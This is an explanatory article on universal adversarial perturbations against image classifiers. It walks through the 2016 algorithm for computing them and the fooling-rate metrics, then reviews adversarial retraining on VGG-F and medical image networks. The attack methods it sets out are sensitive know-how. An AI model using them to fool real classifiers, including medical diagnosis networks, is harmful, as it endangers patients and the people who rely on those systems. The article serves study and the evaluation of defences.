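# Adversarial retraining with universal perturbations

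## Universal perturbations and how a defence against them is tested

A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern, usually too faint to see, that changes a neural network's output on most of the inputs it is added to. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) first showed that such patterns exist for image classifiers in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. In the same paper, they tried a defence called adversarial retraining. They computed several universal perturbations, added them to part of the training data, and trained the network a little longer on the mixture. Testing this defence takes some care, because a network can do well against the perturbations it trained on and still fail against new ones.

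A neural network that classifies images takes the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each class in a fixed list, and returns the class with the highest score. Much of the work on universal perturbations uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, a colour image is 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255, three per pixel.

The scores depend on the network's weights, a very large set of internal numbers. Training runs labelled images through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how wrong the scores are. These adjustments use the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. One pass through the training images is an epoch. Fine-tuning continues training an already trained network for a few more epochs on new or modified data.

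The loss also has a gradient with respect to the input. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and compute how to change each pixel value to increase the loss. A very small change spread over the whole image is often enough to change the label. A per-image perturbation is computed for one particular image, so each new image needs another computation. An attacker computes a universal perturbation once, in advance, and then adds it unchanged to any image. In their survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) call universal perturbations more practical to deploy for this reason.

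### The perturbation budget and the attacker's knowledge

Painting over an image can change a classifier's answer, so an attack is only interesting when the change is small. The perturbation budget is the largest size a perturbation may have, and what it permits depends on the norm, the rule for measuring size. Under the maximum norm (ℓ∞), the size is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 10 lets every value rise or fall by up to 10. Under the Euclidean norm (ℓ2), the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows a big change in one place if the changes elsewhere are small.

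Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited perturbations to 10 under the maximum norm and 2,000 under the Euclidean norm. The average image in ImageNet's validation set (50,000 pictures kept apart from training) has norms of about 250 and 50,000 respectively, so both budgets are roughly 4% of the image's norm. A pattern that changes all 150,528 pixel values by 10 has a Euclidean norm of about 3,900, nearly twice the Euclidean budget, so results under the two norms are not directly comparable. Papers that rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 write the first budget as 10/255.

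For each of six ImageNet networks, a single pattern within the maximum-norm budget changed the predicted label on 78% to 94% of the validation images. The pattern's size alone does not explain this, because on CaffeNet, one of the six networks, a computed universal perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 2,000 changed 85% of the labels, while random patterns of the same norm changed about 10%.

Norm budgets are an imperfect model of real attackers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, but still recommend norm budgets because they are precise, and because a network that fails against the small changes they allow will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too.

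The set-up also specifies what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network, including its weights. In a black-box attack, according to the taxonomy published by NIST (2025), the American standards institute, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may at most be able to submit queries. NIST acknowledges that white-box access is a very strong assumption but justifies it as a way to test defences against the worst case. Keeping the weights secret would not help much here, because the pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for VGG-19, another ImageNet network, changed more than 53% of the labels on each of five other networks.

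### The definition and the 2016 algorithm

Write k(x) for the label the network gives to image x, and v for the perturbation, a list of numbers as long as the image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues look for a v that meets two conditions:

- ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ
- P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn at random from the distribution of natural images

Here p names the norm, ξ is the perturbation budget, and δ is the share of images on which the pattern may fail. With δ = 0.2, the label must change on at least 80% of images. Several later papers use δ for the perturbation itself. *BackWeak* (2025), a paper on planting hidden triggers in networks, still uses this definition but adds that x + v must stay within the valid range of pixel values.

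These conditions don't depend on the image's true label, so the attacker needs images but not their true labels. To find a suitable v, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a set X of 10,000 training images and ran the following loop.

1. Set v to zero.
2. Take an image x from X and add v. If the label of x + v already differs from the label of x, leave v alone and move to the next image.
3. If the label is still the same, compute the smallest extra push Δv that carries x + v across the decision boundary, the border in the space of images where the network's answer switches from one class to another.
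4. Add Δv to v.
5. Project the sum back into the budget by replacing it with the closest pattern of permitted size. For the maximum norm this means cutting every value back to the range from −ξ to ξ. For the Euclidean norm it means shrinking the whole pattern until its length is ξ. A sum already within the budget stays as it is.
6. After the last image, measure the share of X whose label v changes. Stop if it has reached 1 − δ, and otherwise go through X again.

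The projection makes several passes necessary. Suppose the budget is 10 under the maximum norm, v has the value 8 at some pixel, and the next image needs a further push of 5 there. The sum is 13 and the projection cuts it to 10, so the image may end up just short of the boundary. The same push may also carry an earlier image back to its old label.

Although the pattern is a sum of pushes, each made for one image in X, it also works on images outside X. For VGG-F, a small ImageNet network, it changed 93.8% of the labels in X and 93.7% in the validation set. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the boundaries, where the shortest ways out of different images' regions point in related directions, most of them inside a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space. To check this, they drew a random vector from the span of the 100 main directions. It changed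 the label on nearly 38% of images not used to find those directions, compared with 10% for an unrestricted random vector of the same length.

The outcome also depends on the order of the images. Five runs with different shufflings of X gave five different patterns for the network GoogLeNet, and the normalised inner product of any two did not exceed 0.1 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 unrelated ones). One network thus has many universal perturbations, and a defender who has collected ten of them has no reason to think the collection is complete. Each pattern makes the network assign a large share of all images to a few classes, called dominant classes. The algorithm is not designed to produce dominant classes, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suppose that they occupy large regions of the image space.

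Finding the exact smallest push in step 3 is impractical for a deep network, so the 2016 algorithm approximates it with DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. For a linear two-class classifier with score f(x) = w·x + b, the smallest push is exactly −f(x)w/‖w‖², and DeepFool applies the same formula with the network's gradient in place of w. The fast gradient sign method is cruder and takes only one step, moving every pixel value by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

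*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) also gives a targeted form of that step, which lowers the loss for a class the attacker chooses. In *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, Hirano and Takemoto (2019) used this targeted step in the 2016 loop and obtained patterns that send most images to one chosen class. A single gradient step can fail to produce the chosen class, so their version updates the pattern only when the step succeeds. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) applies the same loop to an intrusion detection system, with a gradient step rescaled to a fixed length and restricted to a selected group of input features.

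### Fooling rate, accuracy under attack and targeted success rate

The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added. Accuracy under attack is the share of perturbed inputs that the network still labels correctly, and the error rate is the share it labels incorrectly. The targeted success rate is the share of perturbed inputs that the network assigns to the class the attacker chose. A high fooling rate and a high error rate are different findings, though people often treat them as the same. A small example with ten images and an attacker who wants the label "dog" shows the difference.

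| Image | True class | Label before | Label after | Changed? | Correct after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | dog | yes | no |
| 2 | cat | cat | dog | yes | no |
| 3 | ship | ship | dog | yes | no |
| 4 | ship | ship | dog | yes | no |
| 5 | truck | truck | ship | yes | no |
| 6 | truck | truck | cat | yes | no |
| 7 | cat | cat | cat | no | yes |
| 8 | ship | ship | ship | no | yes |
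| 9 | dog | dog | dog | no | yes |
| 10 | truck | ship | truck | yes | yes |

Seven of the ten labels change, so the fooling rate is 70%. Six of the final labels are wrong, so the error rate is 60% and accuracy under attack is 40%. The fooling rate is higher than the error rate because of image 10, a truck that the network had mistaken for a ship until the perturbation happened to correct the label. The error rate can also be the higher of the two, because an image that keeps the same wrong label counts as an error but not as fooled. The difference between the two rates cannot exceed the error rate on clean images. It could still be large on ImageNet, where the widely used network VGG-16 gets 28.4% of clean test images wrong, based on the accuracy that Hirano and Takemoto report.

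Definitions also vary between papers. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against radar image recognition, defines the fooling rate by counting only images that the network first labelled correctly and then got wrong, which gives 6 out of 9, or 67%, in the example. For targeted attacks, Hirano and Takemoto count every image that ends up in the target class, which gives 5 out of 10. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, leave out images that already belong to the target class, which gives 4 out of 9. The difference is trivial with 1,000 classes but can matter with two or three.

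A low fooling rate does not prove that a network is good, because a classifier that labelled every image "dog" would have a fooling rate of zero. This is one reason to report accuracy on clean images alongside any result under attack, as Carlini and colleagues recommend.

### Three tests of a retrained network

Suppose a defender computes ten universal perturbations against a network, then fine-tunes the network on images that carry them, keeping this stored pool of ten unchanged throughout. The simplest test afterwards is to add the stored perturbations to validation images and measure the fooling rate again. It will probably have dropped, since the network was trained to resist those perturbations. However, the test needs new perturbations more than new images. Universal perturbations carry over to new images almost without loss, so new images add little difficulty. An attacker will use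 a new perturbation, and a network could pass this test by learning to discount the ten stored ones while its boundaries stay just as exposed in other directions.

Testing with a fresh perturbation avoids this problem. The tester runs the algorithm on the retrained network's new weights and measures how often the resulting pattern changes the label. That pattern did not exist during training, so a low fooling rate cannot come from memorising it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) compares a final attack, built after the defence is complete, to evaluating a model on held-out test data. By that analogy, testing on the stored pool is like evaluating on training data. One retraining round consists of computing a pool, fine-tuning on it and testing with a fresh perturbation. A defender can repeat the round on the resulting network.

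The tester must also choose which algorithm produces the fresh perturbation. Using the one that produced the pool allows a clean comparison before and after retraining, but the fooling rate it achieves is only a lower bound on the network's vulnerability, because another algorithm may find a stronger perturbation. For the 2016 algorithm, that bound is rather low. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists the 2016 algorithm's average fooling rate over five undefended ImageNet networks as 82.5%, against 95.9% for the paper's own method at the same budget. On VGG-16 the rates are 78.3% and 98.4%, so a tester with only the older algorithm would conclude that about a fifth of images resist universal perturbations on that network, when hardly any do.

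An attack computed from too few images is misleading in the same way. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), a replication on a small image set, ran the 2016 algorithm with 1,000 images instead of 10,000 and reached a fooling rate of 56% against a target of 80%. If the network had been retrained, the shortfall might have been mistaken for the effect of a defence.

Retraining can also interfere with the attack algorithm. Carlini and colleagues warn that a network trained against one attack may overfit to it by gradient masking, in which the gradient near an image points in a direction that doesn't help the attack. The attack then fails even though perturbations within the budget would still change the label. Rerunning the same algorithm cannot distinguish this from real robustness. Using a stronger or differently built algorithm sometimes can, which makes it a more demanding test.

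Even that test can prove only that a defence fails, not that it works. A fresh perturbation that changes most labels shows that the network is vulnerable, but if it changes few, someone may still find a better attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to attack them with full knowledge of how they worked. A low fooling rate on fresh perturbations is some evidence of robustness, and stronger evidence if several dissimilar algorithms produced them. A low rate on the stored pool is almost no evidence of robustness to new perturbations.

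### Earlier practice: fine-tuning on per-image perturbations

Researchers tried adversarial retraining with per-image perturbations before they tried it with universal ones. In the 2015 DeepFool paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used four small networks, two for handwritten digits (MNIST) and two for the ten-class photograph collection CIFAR-10. They perturbed the training images with DeepFool and fine-tuned each network for five extra epochs on the perturbed images alone, at half the previous learning rate (the size of the weight adjustments). They reused the same perturbed images in all five epochs, which is another similarity to later work with a stored pool.

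They measured robustness as the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, divided by the size of the image. They estimated it by running DeepFool on the fine-tuned network, so the test used fresh perturbations from the same algorithm as the fine-tuning. Robustness rose by about 50% on the digit networks and about 40% on one of the CIFAR-10 networks, Network in Network, whose error on clean images also fell slightly, from 11.5% to 11.2%. In absolute terms, the average perturbation needed to change that network's label rose only from 2.3% of the image's size to about 3%.

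Fine-tuning on fast gradient sign examples gave worse results. It raised the clean error of all four networks, to 21.2% for Network in Network, and could make a network less robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the perturbations were too large. Their suspicion was supported when they doubled and tripled the size of DeepFool's perturbations and the fine-tuned network's robustness declined.

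They also fine-tuned Network in Network on fast gradient sign examples again, at a tenth of the learning rate, and measured its robustness after each epoch with both fast gradient sign and DeepFool. The fast gradient sign measurements exaggerated the benefit and did not show a loss of robustness after the first epoch that DeepFool revealed. A year later, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F on universal perturbations and tested it with a new one computed by the 2016 algorithm. The new perturbation still changed 76.2% of the labels.

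## The first experiment: retraining VGG-F on ten stored perturbations

The retraining experiment takes up one paragraph and two footnotes of *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues released in 2016 and published at a conference in 2017. They ran it on VGG-F, the network where their attack had worked best under the maximum norm. Retraining lowered the fooling rate only modestly, and repeating the procedure did not help. The paper also explains geometrically why a network has so many universal perturbations. A year later, the group used a revised version of that explanation to account for the small gain from retraining.

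### The retraining recipe

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proceeded as follows.

1. They computed ten different universal perturbations for the trained VGG-F and stored them.
2. They went through the training images. Each image had a 50% chance of staying clean and a 50% chance of receiving one perturbation, drawn at random from the stored ten.
3. They fine-tuned VGG-F for five extra epochs on this modified training set.
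4. They ran the 2016 algorithm on the fine-tuned network, with a budget of 10 under the maximum norm, and measured how often the fresh perturbation changed the label on the 50,000 validation images.

Out of every 1,000 training images, about 500 stay clean, and each of the ten perturbations is added to about 50 others. On the full ImageNet training set of roughly 1.28 million images, that is about 64,000 images per perturbation in every epoch. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used ten perturbations because they had already found that one network has many dissimilar universal perturbations.

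In step 2, they scaled the stored pattern v separately for each image, as they describe in a footnote. For an image x, they used x + αv, where α is the smallest multiplier that changes the network's answer. The perturbation's direction therefore comes from the pool, but its size depends on the image. If a pattern changes the network's label for one image at 30% strength and for another only at 90%, the first image enters training with 0.3v added and the second with 0.9v.

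Any image whose label changes under the full-strength perturbation has an α of 1 or less. A typical universal perturbation for VGG-F changes about 94% of labels, so at the start of fine-tuning nearly all the perturbed images carry a pattern no stronger than an attacker's, and many carry a weaker one. For the remaining images, α is above 1, if any multiplier changes their labels. The footnote gives no upper limit for α and doesn't specify whether it is recomputed as the network's weights change during fine-tuning.

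They say they used the variant because it was less prone to overfitting than adding the pattern unchanged to every image. They publish no figures for the comparison, but the claim is plausible. A network can learn to recognise and discount a pattern that always appears at the same strength, and varying the strength makes this a little harder. The variant also resembles the group's earlier experiments with DeepFool, where fine-tuning networks on the smallest perturbations that fooled them made them more robust, but fine-tuning on enlarged perturbations did not.

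### Fooling rates after one round and after two

After the first round, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten new perturbations for the fine-tuned network and trained it for five more epochs on images perturbed with them. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Network tested | Fooling rate of a fresh perturbation | Labels changed, of 50,000 | Labels unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
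| Original VGG-F | 93.7% | 46,850 | 3,150 |
| After one round | 76.2% | 38,100 | 11,900 |
| After two rounds | 80.0% | 40,000 | 10,000 |

The first round of retraining reduced the number of images on which the attack fooled the network by 8,750, but the second raised it by 1,900. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that further rounds never improved on the 76.2% fooling rate, but they don't give the number of rounds or the later rates.

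The first round of retraining produced a modest improvement. It brought VGG-F, the most vulnerable of the paper's six networks to the maximum-norm attack, to about the level of VGG-19, the least vulnerable. VGG-19 was at 77.8% with no defence.

The rise from 76.2% to 80.0% is harder to interpret. With 50,000 validation images, the sampling error on each rate is about 0.2 percentage points, too little to explain a 3.8-point rise. However, each rate comes from one fine-tuned network and one fresh perturbation. Another run of the fine-tuning or the attack might have given a different rate, and the paper includes no estimate of this variation.

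The paper does not state the target fooling rate for these tests, which adds to the uncertainty because the attack stops once it reaches its target. If the target was 80%, a result of 80.0% might only show where the algorithm stopped. The second round could then have left the network somewhat more vulnerable than the table suggests. It is safer to conclude that the second round brought no visible benefit than that it did harm.

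The error rate on clean images rose slightly, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tentatively attribute to overfitting to the perturbed images. They do not report the size of the increase or the accuracy under attack, so it is unclear how many of the 11,900 unchanged labels were correct.

Two missing measurements matter more for understanding the result. The first is the fooling rate of the ten stored perturbations on the fine-tuned network. A rate close to zero would mean that the network had learned those ten but failed to generalise to new ones. A high rate would mean that five epochs had not taught it even those ten, and that longer training might have helped. The second would come from a control network fine-tuned for five epochs on clean images only. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the 17.5-point fall came from the perturbations rather than from five more epochs of training.

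### A reproduction of the attack

Kühne and Tödtli (2020), in *Combining Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the attack on five of the six networks but not the retraining. They used the same budget and number of images. These are the fooling rates they obtained when they tested each perturbation on the network it came from.

| Network | 2016 paper | Kühne and Tödtli |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94% | 90% |
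| GoogLeNet (Inception) | 79% | 82% |
| VGG-16 | 78% | 59% |
| VGG-19 | 78% | 54% |
| ResNet-152 | 84% | 73% |

The perturbations had the same fine line-shaped structures as the originals and looked much like them, so Kühne and Tödtli suspect differences in configuration rather than a basic mistake. They had to guess or research several settings. For instance, the original paper does not identify the exact network weights. The result also depends on how many neighbouring classes DeepFool checks for the nearest boundary, and checking all 1,000 took too much computation for them.

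For VGG-F the two groups differ by about four points, as much as the rise between the first and second rounds of retraining. For VGG-19 they differ by 24 points, more than the whole effect of the first round. These differences don't invalidate the original before-and-after comparison, since one group running one program with fixed settings should get more consistent numbers. In the reproduction, the average over the last five passes typically varied by less than half a point. But the 76.2% figure reflects the particular attack used as much as the retrained network.

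Later work supports the general finding more than the exact number. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) reviews this experiment and two related procedures, and concludes that they increase robustness only slightly, and not to a satisfying level. The paper's own method replaces the stored pool with perturbations computed during training, which addresses the suspicion that networks overfit to the pool. Other researchers later tried the original procedure on medical image classifiers.

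### Why one network has many universal perturbations

The five GoogLeNet patterns had inner products of at most 0.1, so any two of them were at least 84 degrees apart, close to perpendicular. They nevertheless look alike, and a defender who inspected the stored patterns might well mistake them for small variations on one design.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain this by the shape of the decision boundaries. For each image x, let r(x) be the smallest push that changes the label. This push meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction shows which way the boundary faces near that image. They computed r(x) for many validation images on CaffeNet, divided each by its length, and placed the results side by side as the columns of a matrix:

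N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖ … r(xₙ)/‖r(xₙ)‖ ]

The singular values of N measure how strongly the columns concentrate along each of several perpendicular directions. For a linear classifier with two classes, the boundary is a single flat surface, so all the columns are parallel and only one singular value is nonzero. If the columns pointed in random directions, the singular values would decline slowly. On CaffeNet they declined quickly, which is evidence that most of the columns lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

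A perturbation inside this subspace has a good chance of pushing many images towards a boundary at once. Test results support this: a random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors had a fooling rate of nearly 38%, against 10% for an unrestricted one. The 2016 algorithm reached 85% at the same norm. Some gap is expected because the algorithm searches for a good direction instead of picking one at random, but membership of the subspace by itself explains less than half of the algorithm's success.

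The subspace would also explain why the attack needs so few images. A perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed the label GoogLeNet assigned to more than 30% of validation images. If the boundaries near different images face in related directions, a small sample is enough to find some of the shared directions.

### Flat and curved boundaries

The 2016 explanation considers only which way the decision boundaries face. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) turned the explanation into a theorem, then argued that the explanation was incomplete.

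Suppose every image is at distance 1 from its nearest boundary, the boundaries are flat near the images, and all the pushes r(x) lie in a subspace of m dimensions. Then some vector v of length at most √(em)/δ, where e ≈ 2.718, changes the label of all but a share δ of images when added or subtracted. The required length depends on m, not on d, the number of pixel values. Random noise needs a length of about √d, which is 388 for an ImageNet picture.

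The value of m is too large for the theorem to explain how short universal perturbations are in practice. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observe that for deep networks m is typically larger than the number of classes. With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.2, the theorem guarantees a universal perturbation 261 times as long as the typical distance to the boundary. Random noise needs a norm of about 20,000 to fool a classifier on ImageNet, which puts that distance at about 52, so the Euclidean budget of 2,000 is only 39 times the distance. The theorem gives an upper limit, so shorter perturbations do not contradict it, but the flat model does not explain why they exist.

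Their second model adds curvature. A boundary is positively curved along some direction if it bends inward around the image, so that a sideways step crosses it sooner than it would cross a flat surface. Suppose there is a subspace of m dimensions in which the boundaries near almost all images have a curvature of at least κ along most directions. The length needed is then at most

√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) · (1/κ) + 1/√κ

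and the pattern changes the label on at least a share 1 − δ − β of images, where β is the share of directions in the subspace that lack the required curvature. With m = 100, δ = 0.2 and, for illustration, κ = 0.01, the limit is about 31. Quadrupling the curvature reduces it to about 10. Strongly curved boundaries therefore allow short universal perturbations, and a random vector from the curved subspace will usually be one.

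They tested this on LeNet, a small network, with CIFAR-10 images. From 100 training images, they estimated the directions along which the boundaries were most positively curved on average. Then they drew random vectors from the span of the leading directions and scaled them to one fifth of the norm at which random noise fools most images. These vectors changed nearly 85% of validation labels, about as many as the 2016 algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from a subspace built only from the boundary-facing directions did less well. Although it used a much smaller network and smaller images, this experiment is more persuasive than the 38% result on CaffeNet, because random vectors from the subspace matched the results of a deliberate search.

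### What ten stored perturbations leave untouched

Random vectors from the curved subspace again had inner products below 0.1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that this diversity is why retraining helped so little. A network may become robust to some directions in the subspace, but universal perturbations can still exist along the others.

A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the subspace has 100 dimensions, all equally useful to an attacker, and fine-tuning makes the network completely insensitive to ten of them. On average, a random vector in the subspace has a tenth of its squared length in those ten dimensions and the rest in the other 90, so it keeps √0.9, or about 95%, of its effective length. An attacker who reran the algorithm would not need to avoid the stored patterns deliberately.

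The singular values on CaffeNet fall quickly, so the directions are not equally useful. The ten perturbations probably cover some of the most damaging directions, which would make the benefit larger than calculated. The drop in fooling rate from 93.7% to 76.2% is compatible with that.

Neither paper tested this step, however. To do so, one could estimate the subspace before and after fine-tuning and check whether the fresh perturbation lies in the part that the stored pool missed. The 2016 paper does not report the inner products between the fresh perturbation and the stored ones. Its evidence also comes from three networks, with the inner products measured on GoogLeNet, the singular values on CaffeNet and the retraining done on VGG-F. Applying the CaffeNet result to VGG-F is fairly reasonable, because a perturbation computed for CaffeNet changes 74.0% of VGG-F's labels and one computed for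 VGG-F changes 71.8% of CaffeNet's. The link between GoogLeNet and VGG-F is weaker, with corresponding rates of 46.2% and 48.4%.

The later rounds are a more serious problem for the explanation. The fooling rate did not keep falling after the first round, as it should have, if slowly, if each round removed ten directions from a fixed supply of about 100. The supply may be so large that removing twenty directions hardly reduces it, but then it is hard to explain why removing the first ten helped substantially. Alternatively, fine-tuning may create new vulnerable directions, or the second round may undo the protection gained in the first, since its pool contained only perturbations of the already fine-tuned network. Measuring the subspace once, on an unretrained network, is not enough to tell which of these is right.

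### Later evidence on the geometry

Several later papers support the idea that vulnerable directions concentrate in a small subspace. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) looks for the input direction to which a chosen inner layer of the network responds most strongly and uses it as a universal perturbation. The method works from relatively few images, as one would expect if most images share the same sensitive directions.

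Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) prove a related result for two-class classifiers in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*. They take the gradient direction at each image and form the subspace of the k directions along which these gradients vary most. Let s be the share of the total variation that the subspace captures. For any α below √s, the share of images whose gradient direction has less than α of its length inside the subspace is at most (1 − s)/(1 − α²). With s = 0.9 and α = 0.5, this bound is about 13%, so at least half of the gradient's length lies inside the subspace for about 87% of images or more. Under certain smoothness conditions, they use this bound to derive a minimum fooling rate for attacks confined to the subspace.

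This strengthens the case for the 2016 heuristic, with one important restriction. Dohmatob and colleagues define the fooling rate of a subspace by letting the attacker choose a different vector from it for each image. When k is larger than 1, a high rate therefore does not guarantee that any single pattern works on most images. They also criticise the 2017 theorem because its curvature condition is hard to verify in practice, and because the theorem guarantees a universal perturbation only within a subspace that meets a demanding alignment condition.

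Researchers disagree more about where the shared directions come from. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) reports that networks are sensitive to Fourier basis functions, which are regular wave patterns, of specific frequencies, and that combinations of a few of these waves describe at least some universal perturbations. The paper suggests that this sensitivity may come from the convolutional architecture, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. If so, fine-tuning the weights on ten patterns would leave an important cause of the vulnerability in place. That would fit the retraining result without invoking curvature.

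Recent measurements conflict with the curvature account. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) present a new method for measuring curvature that they say corrects errors in earlier estimates. They used an attack on CIFAR-10 networks to search around each test image for perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close. At every boundary point they found both positive and negative curvature. For normally trained networks, the average curvature tended to be negative, meaning that the boundary bends away from the image, even within the subspaces that the attack had found.

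This fits poorly with the 2017 picture of systematically positive curvature but does not refute it. Paiton and colleagues built a separate subspace for each image, choosing directions for closeness to the boundary, whereas the 2017 analysis selected directions for positive curvature averaged over many images. A boundary can bend away from an image along most directions and still bend inward along a few that many images share. In another respect, the new measurements support the retraining argument. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly as Paiton and colleagues added perpendicular directions, and for normally trained networks even the fiftieth perturbation was still hard to see. Blocking ten directions around a single image would therefore leave dozens of others.

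Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, explain why these directions might be difficult to remove. Building on the 2017 curvature analysis, they found directions that are each associated with a particular class. On CIFAR-10, adding one such pattern moves almost any image into the class "frog", and the "frog" score rises along nearly the same curve whatever the image shows. This would account for the dominant classes that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had noticed in 2016. Jetley and colleagues then projected clean images onto the most strongly curved directions and discarded the rest. In many cases, the network needed only a relatively small number of directions to classify about as well as before, which indicates that the directions that make it vulnerable are largely the ones it uses to recognise images.

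On this view, a defence that suppresses vulnerable directions must lose accuracy, and the network stays vulnerable along whichever directions it still uses. Jetley and colleagues demonstrated this with image compression on AlexNet, using per-image perturbations from DeepFool and 2,000 ImageNet test images. They shrank each image from 227 to 200 pixels a side and enlarged it again before classification, which removes some fine detail. The fooling rate of the original perturbations fell from 100% to 32.75%, while clean accuracy fell only from 57.75% to 55.80%. Doubling the size of the perturbations raised the fooling rate to 77.25%. Making them ten times larger raised it to 97.65%, and they were still largely imperceptible. For stronger compression, to 120 or 100 pixels a side, Jetley and colleagues also computed perturbations within the compressed space, which were as effective as the originals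 had been against the unprotected network.

The compressed network looked far safer when tested on the old perturbations than on the new ones, and testing a retrained network on its stored pool can mislead in the same way. The comparison with VGG-F is loose, because compression discards information before classification, while retraining changes the weights. But if Jetley and colleagues are right that accuracy and vulnerability depend on the same directions, then the fact that VGG-F's clean error rose only slightly suggests that the fine-tuned network still uses most of those directions and is therefore still vulnerable to a new perturbation.

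## Five rounds of retraining on medical image classifiers

Kazuhiro Takemoto's group at the Kyushu Institute of Technology applied the ten-perturbation recipe to networks that diagnose disease from medical images. The group ran five rounds on each network and tested it with a fresh perturbation after every round. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) covers skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays. *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases* (Hirano, Koga and Takemoto, 2020) covers a network for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. After five rounds, a fresh perturbation still changed 82.1% of the labels on skin photographs but only 13.1% on retinal scans.

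### Networks, data and changes to the recipe

For the 2021 study, Hirano and colleagues built three Inception V3 classifiers, one each for skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays. As is common when medical images are scarce, they started from weights trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned the whole network on medical images for 50 epochs. The skin photographs show seven kinds of lesion, and about two thirds of them are ordinary moles. The retinal scans fall into four equally common classes: abnormal blood vessel growth, diabetic swelling, deposits called drusen, and normal. The chest X-rays are split equally between normal and pneumonia.

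The COVID-19 study used COVIDNet-CXR Small, an open-source network that classifies images as normal, COVID-19, or pneumonia from other causes. Only 152 of its 13,569 training images show COVID-19.

| Data set | Classes | Training images | Test images | Clean accuracy | Training images per pattern, per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs | 7 | 7,000 | 3,015 | 87.7% | 350 |
| Retinal scans | 4 | 7,840 | 3,360 | 95.5% | 392 |
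| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | 2 | 1,800 | 540 | 97.6% | 90 |
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 3 | 13,569 | 231 | 92.6% | 678 |

The last column is calculated from the recipe. On ImageNet the corresponding number was about 64,000. Each round otherwise followed the VGG-F procedure. Five rounds add 25 epochs of training. They also add 50 perturbations, because each round computes a new pool of ten for the current weights.

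Takemoto's group replaced the 2016 loop's DeepFool step with a single fast gradient step of fixed length, because DeepFool needs more computation and cannot target a chosen class. Their loop runs for at most 15 iterations and keeps a step only if it changes the label or, in a targeted attack, produces the target class.

Neither paper mentions the per-image scaling that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used to reduce overfitting. If Takemoto's group added every pattern at full strength, their networks may have overfitted to the pool more easily than VGG-F did.

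The group set each perturbation budget as a percentage of the average image's norm. Untargeted attacks in the 2021 study used 4% for skin photographs and chest X-rays and 6% for retinal scans, under the Euclidean norm. The COVID-19 study used 2% under the maximum norm, which lets each pixel value change by up to about 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 255.

### Untargeted attacks on skin, retina and chest images

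In a 2021 study, Hirano and colleagues tested random noise on the networks before retraining. The noise had the same norm as the perturbations.

| Data set | Fooling rate before | After five rounds | Labels changed after five rounds | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs | 92.2% | 82.1% | 2,475 of 3,015 | 14.1% |
| Retinal scans | 70.2% | 13.1% | 440 of 3,360 | 1.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 81.7% | 46.7% | 252 of 540 | 2.4% |

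Retraining did not affect accuracy on clean images. On retinal scans, the fooling rate fell by 57 points, compared with 17.5 points for VGG-F after one round. It also kept falling in later rounds, whereas a second round did not improve VGG-F.

The retinal network became much more robust to perturbations from outside its training data, although these came from the same algorithm as the stored pool used for training. This is hard to reconcile with the usual expectation, stated in *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), that a network trained on fixed perturbations will be robust only to those. However, like the VGG-F experiment, the study has no control network fine-tuned on clean images alone.

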